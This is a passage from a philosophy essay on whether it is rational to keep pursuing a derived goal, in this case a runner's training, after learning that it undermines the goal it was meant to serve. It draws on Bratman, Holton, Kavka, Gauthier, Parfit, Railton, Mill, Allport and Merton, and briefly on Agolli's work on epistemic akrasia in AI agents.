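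A defender of coherence could reply that Ana's case shows a different kind of incoherence. She intends to train for the sake of her health while believing that training doesn't serve her health. That combination seems wrong whatever health is worth, which is typical of incoherence. A wide-scope rule could prohibit it, and Ana could satisfy that rule by stopping, by changing her belief, or by training for some other reason. Giving up on health would not be enough to fix the problem, since she would then have no goal for the training to serve.

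This is a fair point about how to use the word "coherence". Even so, the pressure to stop training comes from the loss of the belief that gave her a reason to train, not from the training's clash with her intention to recover.

Ana may find a new reason to run, but it must actually count in favour of running, and she must not have invented it because she was going to run anyway. The argument also doesn't imply that everyone who has forgotten why they adopted a plan should give it up. They may still have good reasons for it, whereas Ana remembers her reason and has learned that it was mistaken.

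### Why incoherence would be a fault

If Ana keeps her incoherent attitudes for another month, we may want to say that she is malfunctioning. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with incoherence, so they would mean different things by this criticism.

Broome thinks coherence consists of requirements in their own right. Ana breaks one whenever she has the forbidden combination of attitudes, whether or not she has good reasons for each. Her persistence is therefore a malfunction of coherence only while she has the whole combination. If she persuades herself that her shoes are to blame, she can keep training without breaking the requirement, although she is treating her evidence badly.

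A further question is whether Ana has any reason to satisfy such requirements. Some philosophers think coherence gives us reasons that we can't derive from anything else, as morality may. Kolodny objects that it would be fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake. Ana would normally give up a belief because of evidence against it, not to make her beliefs coherent.

Other philosophers, including Kiesewetter, try to explain the fault in terms of ordinary reasons. They hold that when a combination of attitudes is incoherent, at least one of them goes against the person's reasons. That explains why we can criticise Ana before we know which attitude is the bad one. But each attitude may be permissible on its own. Suppose it is permissible either to go to the supermarket or to stay at home, and you can get there only by bike. Intending to go, believing that you need the bike, and not intending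 to take it are each permissible, but the combination is incoherent.

Kiesewetter replies that keeping an intention you won't carry out tends to waste resources, and Way has developed a similar idea. Ana, for example, might pay for physiotherapy, buy calcium tablets and keep checking her progress, all for a recovery that her running prevents. On this view, she fails to respond to reasons by persisting, but she could stop the waste by giving up either the recovery or the training.

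Michael Bratman thinks we have a reason to govern our own lives, and that being coherent is part of doing so. On his account, Ana's fault is that she isn't governing her own life in this respect, because she is committed to two plans and can carry out only one. If she were psychologically unable to give up the race, Bratman would say that she couldn't govern herself in this area and so would have no reason to be coherent. The requirement would remain, though, and she would still be irrational. It would also follow that the ruler who can't change his mind has no reason to intend murder.

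Brunero doubts that Bratman can avoid the problem in this way. The ruler may not know that he cannot change his mind. He could reflect carefully, decide to kill his rival, and seem to be governing himself. If he is governing himself, he again has a reason to be coherent, and therefore the unwelcome reason to intend the killing.

On Kolodny's "transparency" account, coherence only seems to give people reasons. If a friend calls Ana irrational, the friend is pointing out what Ana already thinks she has reason to do. If Ana thinks she ought to stop training, the criticism has force for her because she already accepts that conclusion. But if she thinks she ought to race and let her bones suffer, then in her own view her mistake is still intending to recover, not continuing to train. If she has no view about which to do, she ought to form one.

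This account fits the fact that when someone points out a conflict to us, we often feel we already knew about it. It has trouble with a woman who knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she thinks is the only way to kill him. She has gone against her own judgement, yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement by intending the means to her end. Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that the account fails to explain why rationality appears to give us reasons. Way (2009) describes that appearance in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, where a charge of irrationality is a serious criticism in itself, unlike a charge of breaking the rules of etiquette or freemasonry.

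Raz treats incoherence as a sign that rational capacities are working badly, and he takes the word "malfunction" more literally than the others do. It is good to have capacities that work well, because they generally help us do what we have reason to do. But using them well isn't always valuable. A murderer's efficient planning, for example, has no value. For Raz, then, Ana's persistence can be a symptom of malfunction without giving her a reason to stop training or make any other particular change.

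The main objection to Raz's view is that incoherence seems to call for a response. When Ana notices that she intends both to recover and to keep doing what prevents it, she feels pressure to change something. An evaluation of how well she is functioning doesn't explain that pressure. The pressure may come from her particular reasons, such as the pain in her shin and the money she is wasting, but then she should consider those reasons when deciding what to change.

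### What a conflict can't tell us

A similar problem arises for beliefs. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers an artificial agent that holds a conclusion while judging that it isn't justified in holding it, which is called epistemic akrasia. Agolli argues that this conflict alone can't show that the agent should give up the conclusion, even if we built it to correct its own mistakes.

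In one of his cases, an agent examines some software and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't find a specific error. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. In another case, an agent decides that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent rightly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. Both agents have the same kind of conflict between self-assessment and conclusion, but only the one with the invoice should simply withdraw its conclusion.

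Agolli supports this with an invented example. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned against, and only 100 of them come from sound reasoning. Its internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. An agent that gives up everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores −800. An agent that keeps only the 140 conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50.

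Suppose the agent's self-assessment can't use this signal but has a check of its own, and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. It rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps. But 57 of those 101 are sound, so forcing the agent to defer to its self-assessment would lower its score from 50 to 37. A self-assessment can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent, because those cases are not a random sample.

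Agolli also compares two groups of 1,000 conclusions, each containing 100 sound ones. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects everything. In one group 95 of the 140 are sound, and in the other only 45 are. Making the agent withdraw them all changes its score from 50 to 0 in one group and from −50 to 0 in the other. The pattern of conflict is exactly the same, yet withdrawal makes one agent worse and the other better. (The figures show what is possible. Agolli says that the evidence on current language models doesn't establish that any of them work like the agent with the hidden signal.)

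The central point also applies to goals. If we know only that Ana's training conflicts with her intention to recover, we can't tell which she should change. People or machines trained merely to remove such conflicts could therefore become worse, since they might learn to abandon good goals or to stop noticing problems.

The scoring carries over less well. Agolli can compare a belief with a self-assessment because both can be right or wrong about whether the reasoning was sound. If Ana values training only for her health, we can similarly test whether she ends up healthier when she ignores warnings about training or when she heeds them. If most of the warnings she ignored were mistaken, her reluctance to stop would be some evidence that the training was safe. But if she loves running for its own sake, her health record can't show how much that love should count.

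Besides knowing that her goals conflict, Ana knows that she took up training for her health, and her doctor has shown her the fracture and the thinning bone. Agolli's evaluator, by contrast, had found no specific error in the software investigation. Unless Ana has another reason to train, her case is much closer to the invoice case.

Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should lead an agent to check its conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. The agent may also have good reason to postpone an irreversible action while it checks. This is harder to apply to goals, because someone who never acts on a goal hardly has it. But Ana could keep her place in the race and stop running until she has had a second scan. If the doctor is wrong, she will have lost some fitness, whereas running on the fracture could do irreversible damage.

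## When keeping to the derived goal is still rational

In four years of training, Ana kept running despite sore legs, bad weather and her neighbour's remark that running ruins the legs. If she had reconsidered each time whether training was still good for her, she would rarely have finished a week's plan and would often have stopped for no good reason. So keeping to a derived goal can serve the source goal even when the two seem to conflict. Whether this can justify carrying on now that Ana has seen the scans depends on why it was sensible to keep going before.

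### Why people don't reopen every plan

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people plan in advance. Deliberation takes time and effort, so nobody can do much of it at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, his wife can plan to meet him, and he can work out how to get to the airport after seeing an old friend that afternoon. None of this would work if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

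You can't rationally intend to do something you believe you can't do, so if you learn that the theatre has burned down, you have to rethink your evening. News such as a good review of the play gives you no reason to reconsider. Other cases fall in between, such as when the tickets cost more than you expected, or you pass a hall where a string quartet is about to play. If you stopped to think, you might decide to hear the quartet, but you would also have to check that this suited your other plans, and you might miss the start of both performances. If you would enjoy the quartet only slightly more, rethinking isn't worth the trouble, and you can reasonably go to the play.

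People usually rely on habit to settle whether to reconsider an intention, because calculating whether it's worth the trouble would itself take thought. Bratman considers such a habit reasonable if its long-run effects on how well the person's rational desires are satisfied are good enough. If a reasonable habit leads someone not to reconsider, it is reasonable for her to act on her original intention, even if she would have changed her mind on reflection. Some of the benefits come from being predictable. You will be more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely cancels, and to put up with the early months of writing a book if you know you won't drop it at the first excuse.

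Ana's habit of ignoring small aches may well have been reasonable in this sense. But Bratman holds that someone with a reasonable habit must still reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to change it, even after counting the time and effort of rethinking it. The exception is when she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. Rethinking the training would take Ana an evening or two, and the training could damage her bones. So she has to reconsider, though she might still decide to run.

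### A rule that is usually right

We can work out how much evidence it takes to defeat this defence. Suppose that Ana has a rule of doing every session in her plan, which she adopted for the sake of her health. On 100 mornings, something makes her suspect that running would do her harm. On 10 of them she is right, and breaking the rule would gain her 10 units of health. On the other 90 she is only stiff or tired, and breaking the rule would lose her 3. If she breaks the rule on all 100 mornings, the result is:

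$$10 \times 10 - 90 \times 3 = -170$$

Keeping the rule every time scores 0. If Ana can't tell the two kinds of morning apart, she should therefore run on all of them, even though she knows she will harm herself on 10 of them. This is coherent, and she is responding well to her evidence.

Now let $p$ be the probability that the conflict is real on a particular morning. Breaking the rule is better on average if:

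$$10p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{3}{13} \approx 0.23$$

Without further information, $p$ is 0.10 and Ana should run. But suppose that when her physiotherapist warns her not to run, the conflict is real 80 per cent of the time. Breaking the rule after such a warning gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 on average. Ana defended the rule because she couldn't identify the exceptions herself, but her physiotherapist can.

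"Right 80 per cent of the time" could also mean that the physiotherapist judges 80 per cent of the harmful mornings correctly and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. She would then give 8 correct warnings and 18 false alarms, so only 31 per cent of her warnings would be right. That is still above the threshold, but heeding a warning would gain Ana an average of only 1. If the physiotherapist judged 70 per cent of each kind correctly, she would give 7 correct warnings and 27 false alarms, and Ana would lose 11 overall by heeding them.

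Even those warnings can be worth investigating. Suppose a test could show for certain whether running would be harmful that day. If Ana used it on all 100 mornings, she would gain 100 before subtracting the burden of testing, so it would be worthwhile only if that burden were less than 1 per test. If she used it only after the less accurate physiotherapist's 34 warnings, she would gain 70 before that subtraction, so it would be worthwhile with a burden of up to about 2 per test.

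Ana could object that exceptions weaken the rule. If she skips one session on good advice, she may find it easier to skip another because it is raining. We can include this effect in the calculation. If every justified exception also led her to skip one harmless session, heeding the first physiotherapist's warning would still gain 7.4 − 3 = 4.4. The benefit would disappear only if each exception led her to skip about two and a half extra sessions on average.

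The doctor's report also shows that the training as a whole, not just one morning of it, is weakening Ana's bones, so she may no longer lose 3 by resting on the other 90 mornings. If so, she has lost her reason for having the rule, and it would be a mistake to treat the report as a single exception to it.

### Resolutions and temptation

People also make plans because they expect to be tempted. Ana might decide in the evening to run at six, knowing that she will want to stay in bed when the alarm goes off. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, calls this kind of intention a resolution, and says it is meant partly to defeat contrary desires that the person expects to have. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires.

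The word "unreasonably" is needed because some resolutions aren't worth keeping. In Holton's example, someone resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. Persisting would be stubborn. Holton adds that someone isn't weak-willed if she revises a resolution because she now believes it rested on a false premise, unless the desire she was trying to resist produced that belief. So Ana could stop training because of the scans without being weak-willed. We might be more suspicious if she decided at six on a cold morning that her shin felt strange, because not wanting to train could have produced that belief.

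It isn't obvious how a resolution can make resisting rational. Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon, although no single cigarette will do her much harm. Smoking this morning seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today, but it would have been reasonable if she had resolved to stop next week. The resolution seems to have created a reason out of nothing, which is the bootstrapping problem from the last section.

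Holton answers that reconsidering a resolution is different from revising it. The smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when she wants a cigarette. If she does reopen it, the fact that she made the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may rationally decide to smoke. He compares this with living under a perverse god who punishes people for correct long division. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but avoiding long division would be perfectly rational, though inconvenient.

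The same distinction applies where there is no temptation. Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, describes someone defending a ship against an attacker who is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With time, she could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. Because she expects other attacks, she plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc and turns her attention elsewhere. If she reconsidered when the time came, she would do better to change the plan. But it was rational to plan not to reconsider, because this saved her attention, even though it used more missiles.

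Temptation can change what a person thinks is best as well as what she wants. Bales and Handfield (2021) point out that giving in can then look rational given her present beliefs and desires, but irrational given her resolution. In his later book, Holton describes a resolution as an intention together with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. This is a good objection to the view that the second intention is enough to explain how people resist temptation. It is less damaging to the claim that they are often right to resist, because a person can have good reason to distrust judgements she makes under temptation, whatever enables her to ignore them.

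That is also the kind of special reason for distrust that Bratman allows. If it seems obvious to Ana at six in the morning that rest would be healthier, she can reasonably wait until lunchtime to decide. She can't discount the scans in this way, because her wish to stay in bed didn't produce them. If anything, she should worry about being tempted to run, because she loves it and her friends want her back. Once she has decided to stop, she may therefore need a resolution not to start again.

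### The toxin puzzle

So far, persistence has been rational because Ana might make a mistake, be tempted or waste time. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational to carry out a commitment even when you know everything relevant, including that doing so will do you no good.

The argument often begins with a story from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You can't use tricks such as hiring someone to force you to drink or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

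You would happily be ill for a day to get a million dollars, so you have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. You will then have no reason to drink it, and a good reason not to. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

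According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary person couldn't form this intention just by deciding to. But *Toxic intentions* (2024) reports three experiments suggesting that people ordinarily understand intentions to be as voluntary as decisions and not to require a reason to act. These results are evidence about the concept of intention, and they don't show that anyone could win the million or that the winner should drink the toxin.

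Edward McClennen thinks the winner should drink the toxin. On his theory of "resolute choice", which Bratman discusses, you should adopt a plan if being able to carry it out benefits you, and then carry it out. Someone who reliably did this could form the intention, win the money and be ill for a day, while someone who always reconsidered would not win the money. McClennen treats this as a problem of coordination between your self at midnight and your self in the afternoon. He argues that Bratman should accept the solution because Bratman already thinks that coordination can justify stable plans.

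Bratman disagrees. He argues that by the afternoon, drinking the toxin would obviously only make you ill, so you ought to reconsider and not drink it. Holton agrees that if you reconsider, you should decide not to drink, but he is less sure whether you should reconsider. He imagines a world in which people could get food and shelter only by intending to endure pointless suffering afterwards. Parents there would teach their children not to reconsider such intentions, and he thinks this habit would be rational. But real people almost never face toxin cases, so they have little opportunity to acquire the habit or benefit from it.

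Ana's case differs even from the toxin case. There, you knew when you formed the intention that drinking the toxin would be pointless, but the intention was profitable anyway. Ana began training because she thought the running itself would help her, and nobody paid her for intending to run.

### Gauthier's harvest

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts a story from Hume about a commitment between two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. Gauthier is one of the farmers, and his crops are ready first, so his neighbour would have to help him before getting anything in return. Gauthier doesn't care about his neighbour, and he is going to sell his farm and retire to Florida after the harvest, so his reputation will no longer matter.

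Suppose that receiving help adds 10 to a farmer's score and giving it subtracts 4. Once his neighbour has helped him, Gauthier would score 4 more by breaking his word. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so they harvest alone and each scores 0. If they could trust each other, each would score 10 − 4 = 6.

Gauthier would like to give his assurance and then break it, which would be worth 10. But he is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so the assurance has to be sincere. This means he must intend to help when he gives it, so he can't plan to give it and then not help. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it, and he argues that this gives him sufficient reason to help when the time comes. If he thought he would then have a better reason not to help, he couldn't sincerely promise to help now.

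According to Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Gauthier thinks you should keep a commitment only if you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment at all. Helping passes this test because it leaves Gauthier with 6, instead of the 0 he would have had without a commitment, even though he could now get 10 by not helping.

The test offers Ana little support, since on the earlier figures training has lowered her chance of good health. Gauthier also says that people can reasonably change their minds when a situation turns out significantly different from what they expected, though he doesn't pursue the point there. Ana didn't know that her training would weaken her bones, whereas the farmer always knew that helping would be a burden.

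### Rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be in our interests to become people who keep their commitments, but denies that this makes it rational to act on every one of them. In a case he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless, and leaves. But while the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. It was rational to take the drug, but these acts are still irrational. They didn't even help to convince the robber, who had seen the man take the drug and knew what it did.

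Gauthier argued that it is rational to act on a disposition if it is in our interests to have it. Parfit tests this with a story about two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, and has good reason to expect this to protect him. But one day the first man makes a mistake and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational to refuse to hand over the coconut and die, because it was reasonable to acquire the disposition to ignore threats.

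Gauthier later revised his view so that we needn't act on a disposition once we learn that acquiring it made our lives go worse. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats saved the man's life last year, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better overall, so on the revised view he should still refuse the coconut. That is hard to believe, since he could hand it over and soon be free.

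Ana might be tempted to reason in a similar way. Suppose that her first three years of running gained her 30 units of health, and continuing would now cost her 15. Even if she carried on, she would be better off than if she had never started. But this isn't a reason to carry on, because she keeps the 30 either way. The farmer received help because he was committed to giving it in return, whereas none of Ana's past benefits depended on her being committed to run this autumn. (Experiments on sunk costs have found that people often persist because of what they have already spent, but that is a different kind of reasoning.)

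Gauthier could avoid the coconut problem by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in our interests. Parfit points out that this would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is asking for help. Once he has been helped and is leaving for Florida, he would be better off losing that disposition for long enough to break his word.

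Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's early argument. Gauthier began with the theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for us, and argued that it would be best for us to believe a different theory. The two theories conflict, so if the first is true, the second is false, and if the first is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. So the benefits of believing that we should keep our commitments don't show that this belief is true.

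Parfit seems right about this, but it doesn't follow that the farmer should break his word. He may owe his neighbour help because the neighbour relied on him, a moral reason that doesn't depend on the farmer's interests. Gauthier deliberately set such reasons aside because he was trying to defend keeping one's word on grounds of rationality alone.

### The charge of rule worship

J. J. C. Smart raised a similar problem for rule utilitarians, who justify rules by their consequences but judge each act by whether it follows the rules. In his example, as Bratman describes it, a person on a desert island has made a promise to someone who is dying. Keeping promises generally has good consequences, but breaking this one would have better ones. A utilitarian who cares about rules only because of their consequences seems to have no reason to keep the promise, and Smart called keeping it anyway "superstitious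 rule-worship". Ana would be open to the same charge if she knew that this was one of the 10 harmful mornings and still ran because her rule is good for her health.

R. M. Hare argues in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people need to think about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple principles that they have learned to take seriously. At the critical level, they choose those principles by their consequences and decide what to do when the principles conflict. An archangel with perfect knowledge and no bias could think at the critical level all the time. Humans lack information, run out of time and make excuses for themselves, so they usually do better to follow their principles, even when an exception looks attractive.

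This is a good defence of Ana's behaviour on an ordinary doubtful morning. But it relies on her limitations, so it gives her no reason to run when she can safely think at the critical level. She can do that now, even though she is not an archangel, because she is at home with a set of scans and has had a month to consider them.

Brad Hooker defends rules differently in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He argues that someone can justify rules by their consequences without having an overriding aim of producing the best consequences, as Smart's charge assumes she must. She may accept this theory of morality because it fits and explains her considered moral convictions better than other theories do. If she keeps a promise when breaking it would do somewhat more good, she isn't betraying a more basic aim, because doing the most good was never her overriding aim. Hooker's code also includes a rule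 about preventing disasters, so she needn't keep a trivial promise when the result would be terrible.

Unlike Hare's reply, Hooker's can justify keeping a rule even when the agent is certain that breaking it would do more good. But it works only if the agent isn't following the rule for the sake of the consequences. Ana adopted her rule for her health, so she can't use Hooker's reply unless she now has some other reason for keeping the rule.

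Bratman argues that Smart's objection applies to agents who try to justify both their rules and each act. Someone designing an AI planning system with limited resources can instead choose whichever strategy for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, even if the system will sometimes keep to a plan when it would obviously do better to change. Bratman offers this only as a conjecture. If he is right, a machine that persisted in this way could be working as its designers intended, while a person who reasoned the same way about her own plans could be failing to respond to her reasons.

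### Juan's devotion

Some commitments aren't rules, and people sometimes act on them without a justification in mind. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton describes Juan, who is devoted to his wife, Linda. When a friend remarks on how attentive he is, Juan says he loves her and it means a lot to him to do things for her. He doesn't calculate how much good each kindness will do. But he believes relationships like theirs make the world better, and he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

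Juan and Linda live apart during the week and usually meet every other weekend. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip. The fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, which might have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness. On Railton's view, the trip may therefore be wrong, but Juan may still be right to have the character that leads him to make it. If he were willing to cancel whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, he would love Linda less, and the world might be worse overall.

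Juan can therefore stay devoted to Linda after discovering that one trip wasn't for the best, but some other discoveries should end that devotion. If he learned that his constant attention was making Linda ill, or that he had been helping her cheat her employees, these facts would count against the way he lives. If he ignored them, he would no longer be the man Railton describes. Some attachments stop depending on any further justification, but Juan's still depends on one, even though he rarely thinks about it.

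Ana could love running the way Juan loves Linda. She needn't think about her health every time she runs, and she could reasonably enjoy a run in the rain even if it gave her a cold. The doctor's report is more like the news that Juan's attention is making Linda ill, because it concerns years of training rather than a single run. If Ana's love of running still depends on its fitting into a healthy life, the report should lead her to change how she runs.

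### Whether the reason survives the disclosure

To decide whether a commitment still justifies carrying on, we can ask why it was worth making and whether that reason still holds given what the agent has just learned. Learning that carrying on will be unpleasant or difficult isn't enough to justify stopping, since she may have expected that when she committed. The farmer expected his neighbour's harvest to be hard work, and Ana expected some mornings to be cold.

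If the commitment protected her from her own errors, it is justified only as long as she would do worse by judging for herself. A reliable warning can remove that justification, but a neighbour's remark does not. If the commitment protected her from temptation, she still has reason to keep it when the temptation returns, but not once she discovers that she was wrong about what was good for her. If it saved her the trouble of deliberating, she has little reason to keep it once she knows that the stakes are high and she has time to think.

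An agent may still have a reason to pursue a derived goal if someone else has relied on the agent's commitment to it. Suppose Ana promised in the spring to pace Marta, a slower runner in her group, for the whole marathon. Marta then paid for her place and trained all summer at the agreed speed. The doctor's report doesn't change any of this, so Ana still has a reason to run that is unrelated to her own health.

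That reason may not be strong enough. Holton thinks that people who have made reciprocal agreements should normally keep them without reopening the question, but should reconsider if something far more important comes up. Serious damage to Ana's bones would qualify. She should tell Marta about the fracture now, while there is time to find another pacemaker.

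## When a means has become an end

Ana took up running for her health, but after four years she may have come to love it for its own sake. People who learn to cook to save money, or study law to please their parents, often end up caring about cooking or law. If something like this has happened to Ana, the doctor's report leaves her with a different and harder problem, because she now has to weigh her love of running against her health.

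### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. But people plainly desire money, fame and virtue, often for their own sake. If these are separate ends, happiness is not the only one, so Mill needed to explain how a means can become an end.

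Mill's answer begins with things that people enjoy naturally, such as music. For someone who loves music, listening is part of her happiness rather than a means to it. Happiness has many parts, so a person who wants one of them for itself still wants happiness.

Mill then argues that something can become part of a person's happiness even if it began only as a means. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. But they associate it so strongly with everything else they want that they come to want it for itself. A man's desire to own money can keep growing while his desire for what it buys fades. By then, having money makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. Power and fame can become ends in the same way, though Mill thinks they also give some pleasure from the start, which money does not.

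Mill thinks the desire for virtue develops in the same way. People first want virtue only because it brings pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. For example, a child may tell the truth to avoid a scolding. Later she feels pleased when she is honest and ashamed when she isn't, and she wants to be honest even when nobody would find out if she lied.

Mill approves of this process because our original desires supply few pleasures, and the acquired ones can last longer, occupy more of our lives and even be more intense. If Ana has come to love running, she has gained a source of happiness that doesn't depend on what running does for her bones.

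Habit is a different case. Mill thinks that the will grows out of desire but can separate from it, so that people keep doing what they no longer want to do, or want to do only because they always have. A habit can work against a person's considered preference, as harmful indulgences often do, or it can carry out her general intention, as when an honest person no longer has to think about whether to lie. Out of habit, Ana may put on her running shoes on a Tuesday without wanting to run or expecting it to help her. Running is then neither a means nor an end for her, and Mill says that habit gives us no reason to presume that something is good in itself.

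The least convincing part of Mill's account is his claim that desiring something for itself and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) discusses the similar idea that people help others only for the good feeling it gives them, and replies that helping someone wouldn't feel good unless you already cared about that person. Similarly, finishing a hard session may please Ana because she wanted to finish it. Mill can be right about how people acquire new ends even if some of those ends are not parts of their happiness.

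### Motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport called this process "functional autonomy". In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychoanalysts and the psychologist William McDougall, who traced all adult interests back to a few inborn drives. Allport agreed that every motive has an origin, but he thought the connection was only historical, just as a grown tree no longer lives off the seed it came from.

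In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living is now a rich banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a musician who first practised because someone had insulted his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money. A woman who never wanted a child looks after him at first because she fears the neighbours and the law, but she comes to love him. Years later, she still stands by him even though he is a criminal who drains her savings and the neighbours blame her for indulging him.

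Allport also describes a businessman who has long been financially secure but keeps working to carry out his plans until he ruins his health. Such men sometimes work themselves back into poverty for the same reason. If he first went into business to be comfortable and secure, he is now undermining that source goal by pursuing the goal he derived from it.

Allport supports these stories with experiments. Rats that learned a task only because they were hungry often kept performing it when full. In another experiment, rats kept using a long, difficult path for a time after learning a short, easy one. In a third, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with a chemical, which made the rats scratch them. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements.

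These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but Allport also needs to show that it can become an end in itself. A rat that scratches a healthy ear may not want to scratch for its own sake. Allport also counts tics and phobias as functionally autonomous, along with the love of art. A person with a phobia of trains usually doesn't think that avoiding trains is worthwhile, and might pay to lose the fear. Harry Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires (desires about one's own desires) offers one way to distinguish the phobia from the love of art.

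Allport cites a man with a phobia who had traced his terror to a locomotive that frightened him early in life. He could explain why he had been afraid then, but not why he was still afraid, and the discovery gave him no relief. Similarly, we shouldn't expect Ana's love of running to disappear because she now understands where it came from or has learned that running isn't healthy.

Allport expected behaviourists to object that the old motive is still at work, triggered by some stimulus in the person's surroundings. For example, an angler who has always fished in warm June weather may want to go fishing whenever the thermometer in his city home shows the right temperature. Allport replied that this explanation treats people as too passive. Someone who loves art seeks it out, and notices more about it in the newspaper than other readers do.

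McDougall objected that if skills could become motives, our most practised skills should be our strongest motives. Yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport concedes that a perfected skill no longer motivates us, and says that only unfinished skills do. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive. People pursue art, science and love for a lifetime because nobody ever finishes them. Running might keep Ana's interest for the same reason, since she can always try to run faster.

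Allport could still be wrong about particular cases. The sailor may miss the company of a crew, and the rich man who hoards may still be afraid of being poor. Their motives would then depend on something in the present, just not what we first thought. To find out whether a goal has become independent, we have to take away everything else that might support it.

### Officials and their rules

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in officials, which he called the "displacement of goals". An organisation adopts a rule for some purpose and trains its staff to follow it. In time they come to value following the rule for its own sake, and then they can't adjust when it no longer suits the case.

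Suppose a housing office requires applicants to show their original tenancy agreement, so that people can't claim for homes they never rented. A woman's agreement was destroyed when her flat burned down. She brings the fire report and a letter from her landlord, which together prove that she lived there. The official doesn't suspect her of fraud, but he turns her away because he can't tick the form's box for the original agreement.

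Someone could defend a strict official by arguing that officials make more mistakes when they allow exceptions. This is the same defence as for Ana's training rule, and it may be correct in many offices. But an official who relies on it still cares about preventing fraud and, unlike Merton's official, would welcome a rule that prevented it equally well without turning away people whose papers had burned.

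Merton had written about the general pattern two years earlier, in *Social Structure and Anomie*. He contrasts groups that turn their procedures into ends with groups that stress a goal so heavily that members will use any means to reach it. An office that relaxes its rules too readily could therefore develop the opposite problem.

We should also be careful about saying that a particular official values the rules for their own sake. He may follow them because his supervisor checks the forms and nobody checks what happens to the applicants. In that case, he still follows the rules as a means, but to keep his job rather than to prevent fraud. Sociologists who look only at his behaviour could easily confuse this with valuing the rules for their own sake.

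### What the change means for Ana

The argument that Ana should stop training, whether or not she keeps health as a goal, assumed that she trained only for her health. If she now loves running for itself, the argument fails, because she has a reason to run that the scans don't affect.

The doctor has still corrected one of her beliefs, and she has lost one of her reasons to run. But two things that she values for their own sakes still conflict. She is like someone who loves both her job in Lisbon and her family in Oslo. Neither is a faulty means to the other, and she will lose something whichever she chooses.

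She started running four years ago for her health, but that doesn't settle which of the two matters more to her now, or which is more worth having. If health matters more, it is because of what poor bones would do to the rest of her life.

Ana's love of running doesn't mean that she should carry on with her current training. On the earlier figures, a love of running worth 20 makes full training worth 21. But she would still be running in three short sessions a week, and if those give her 14 of the 20, their value rises from 18 to 32.

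She still has an 80 per cent chance of sliding back into full training if she rejoins the group, which earlier made the Thursday suppers, worth 12, the better choice. Rejoining is now worth:

$$0.2 \times 32 + 0.8 \times 21 = 23.2$$

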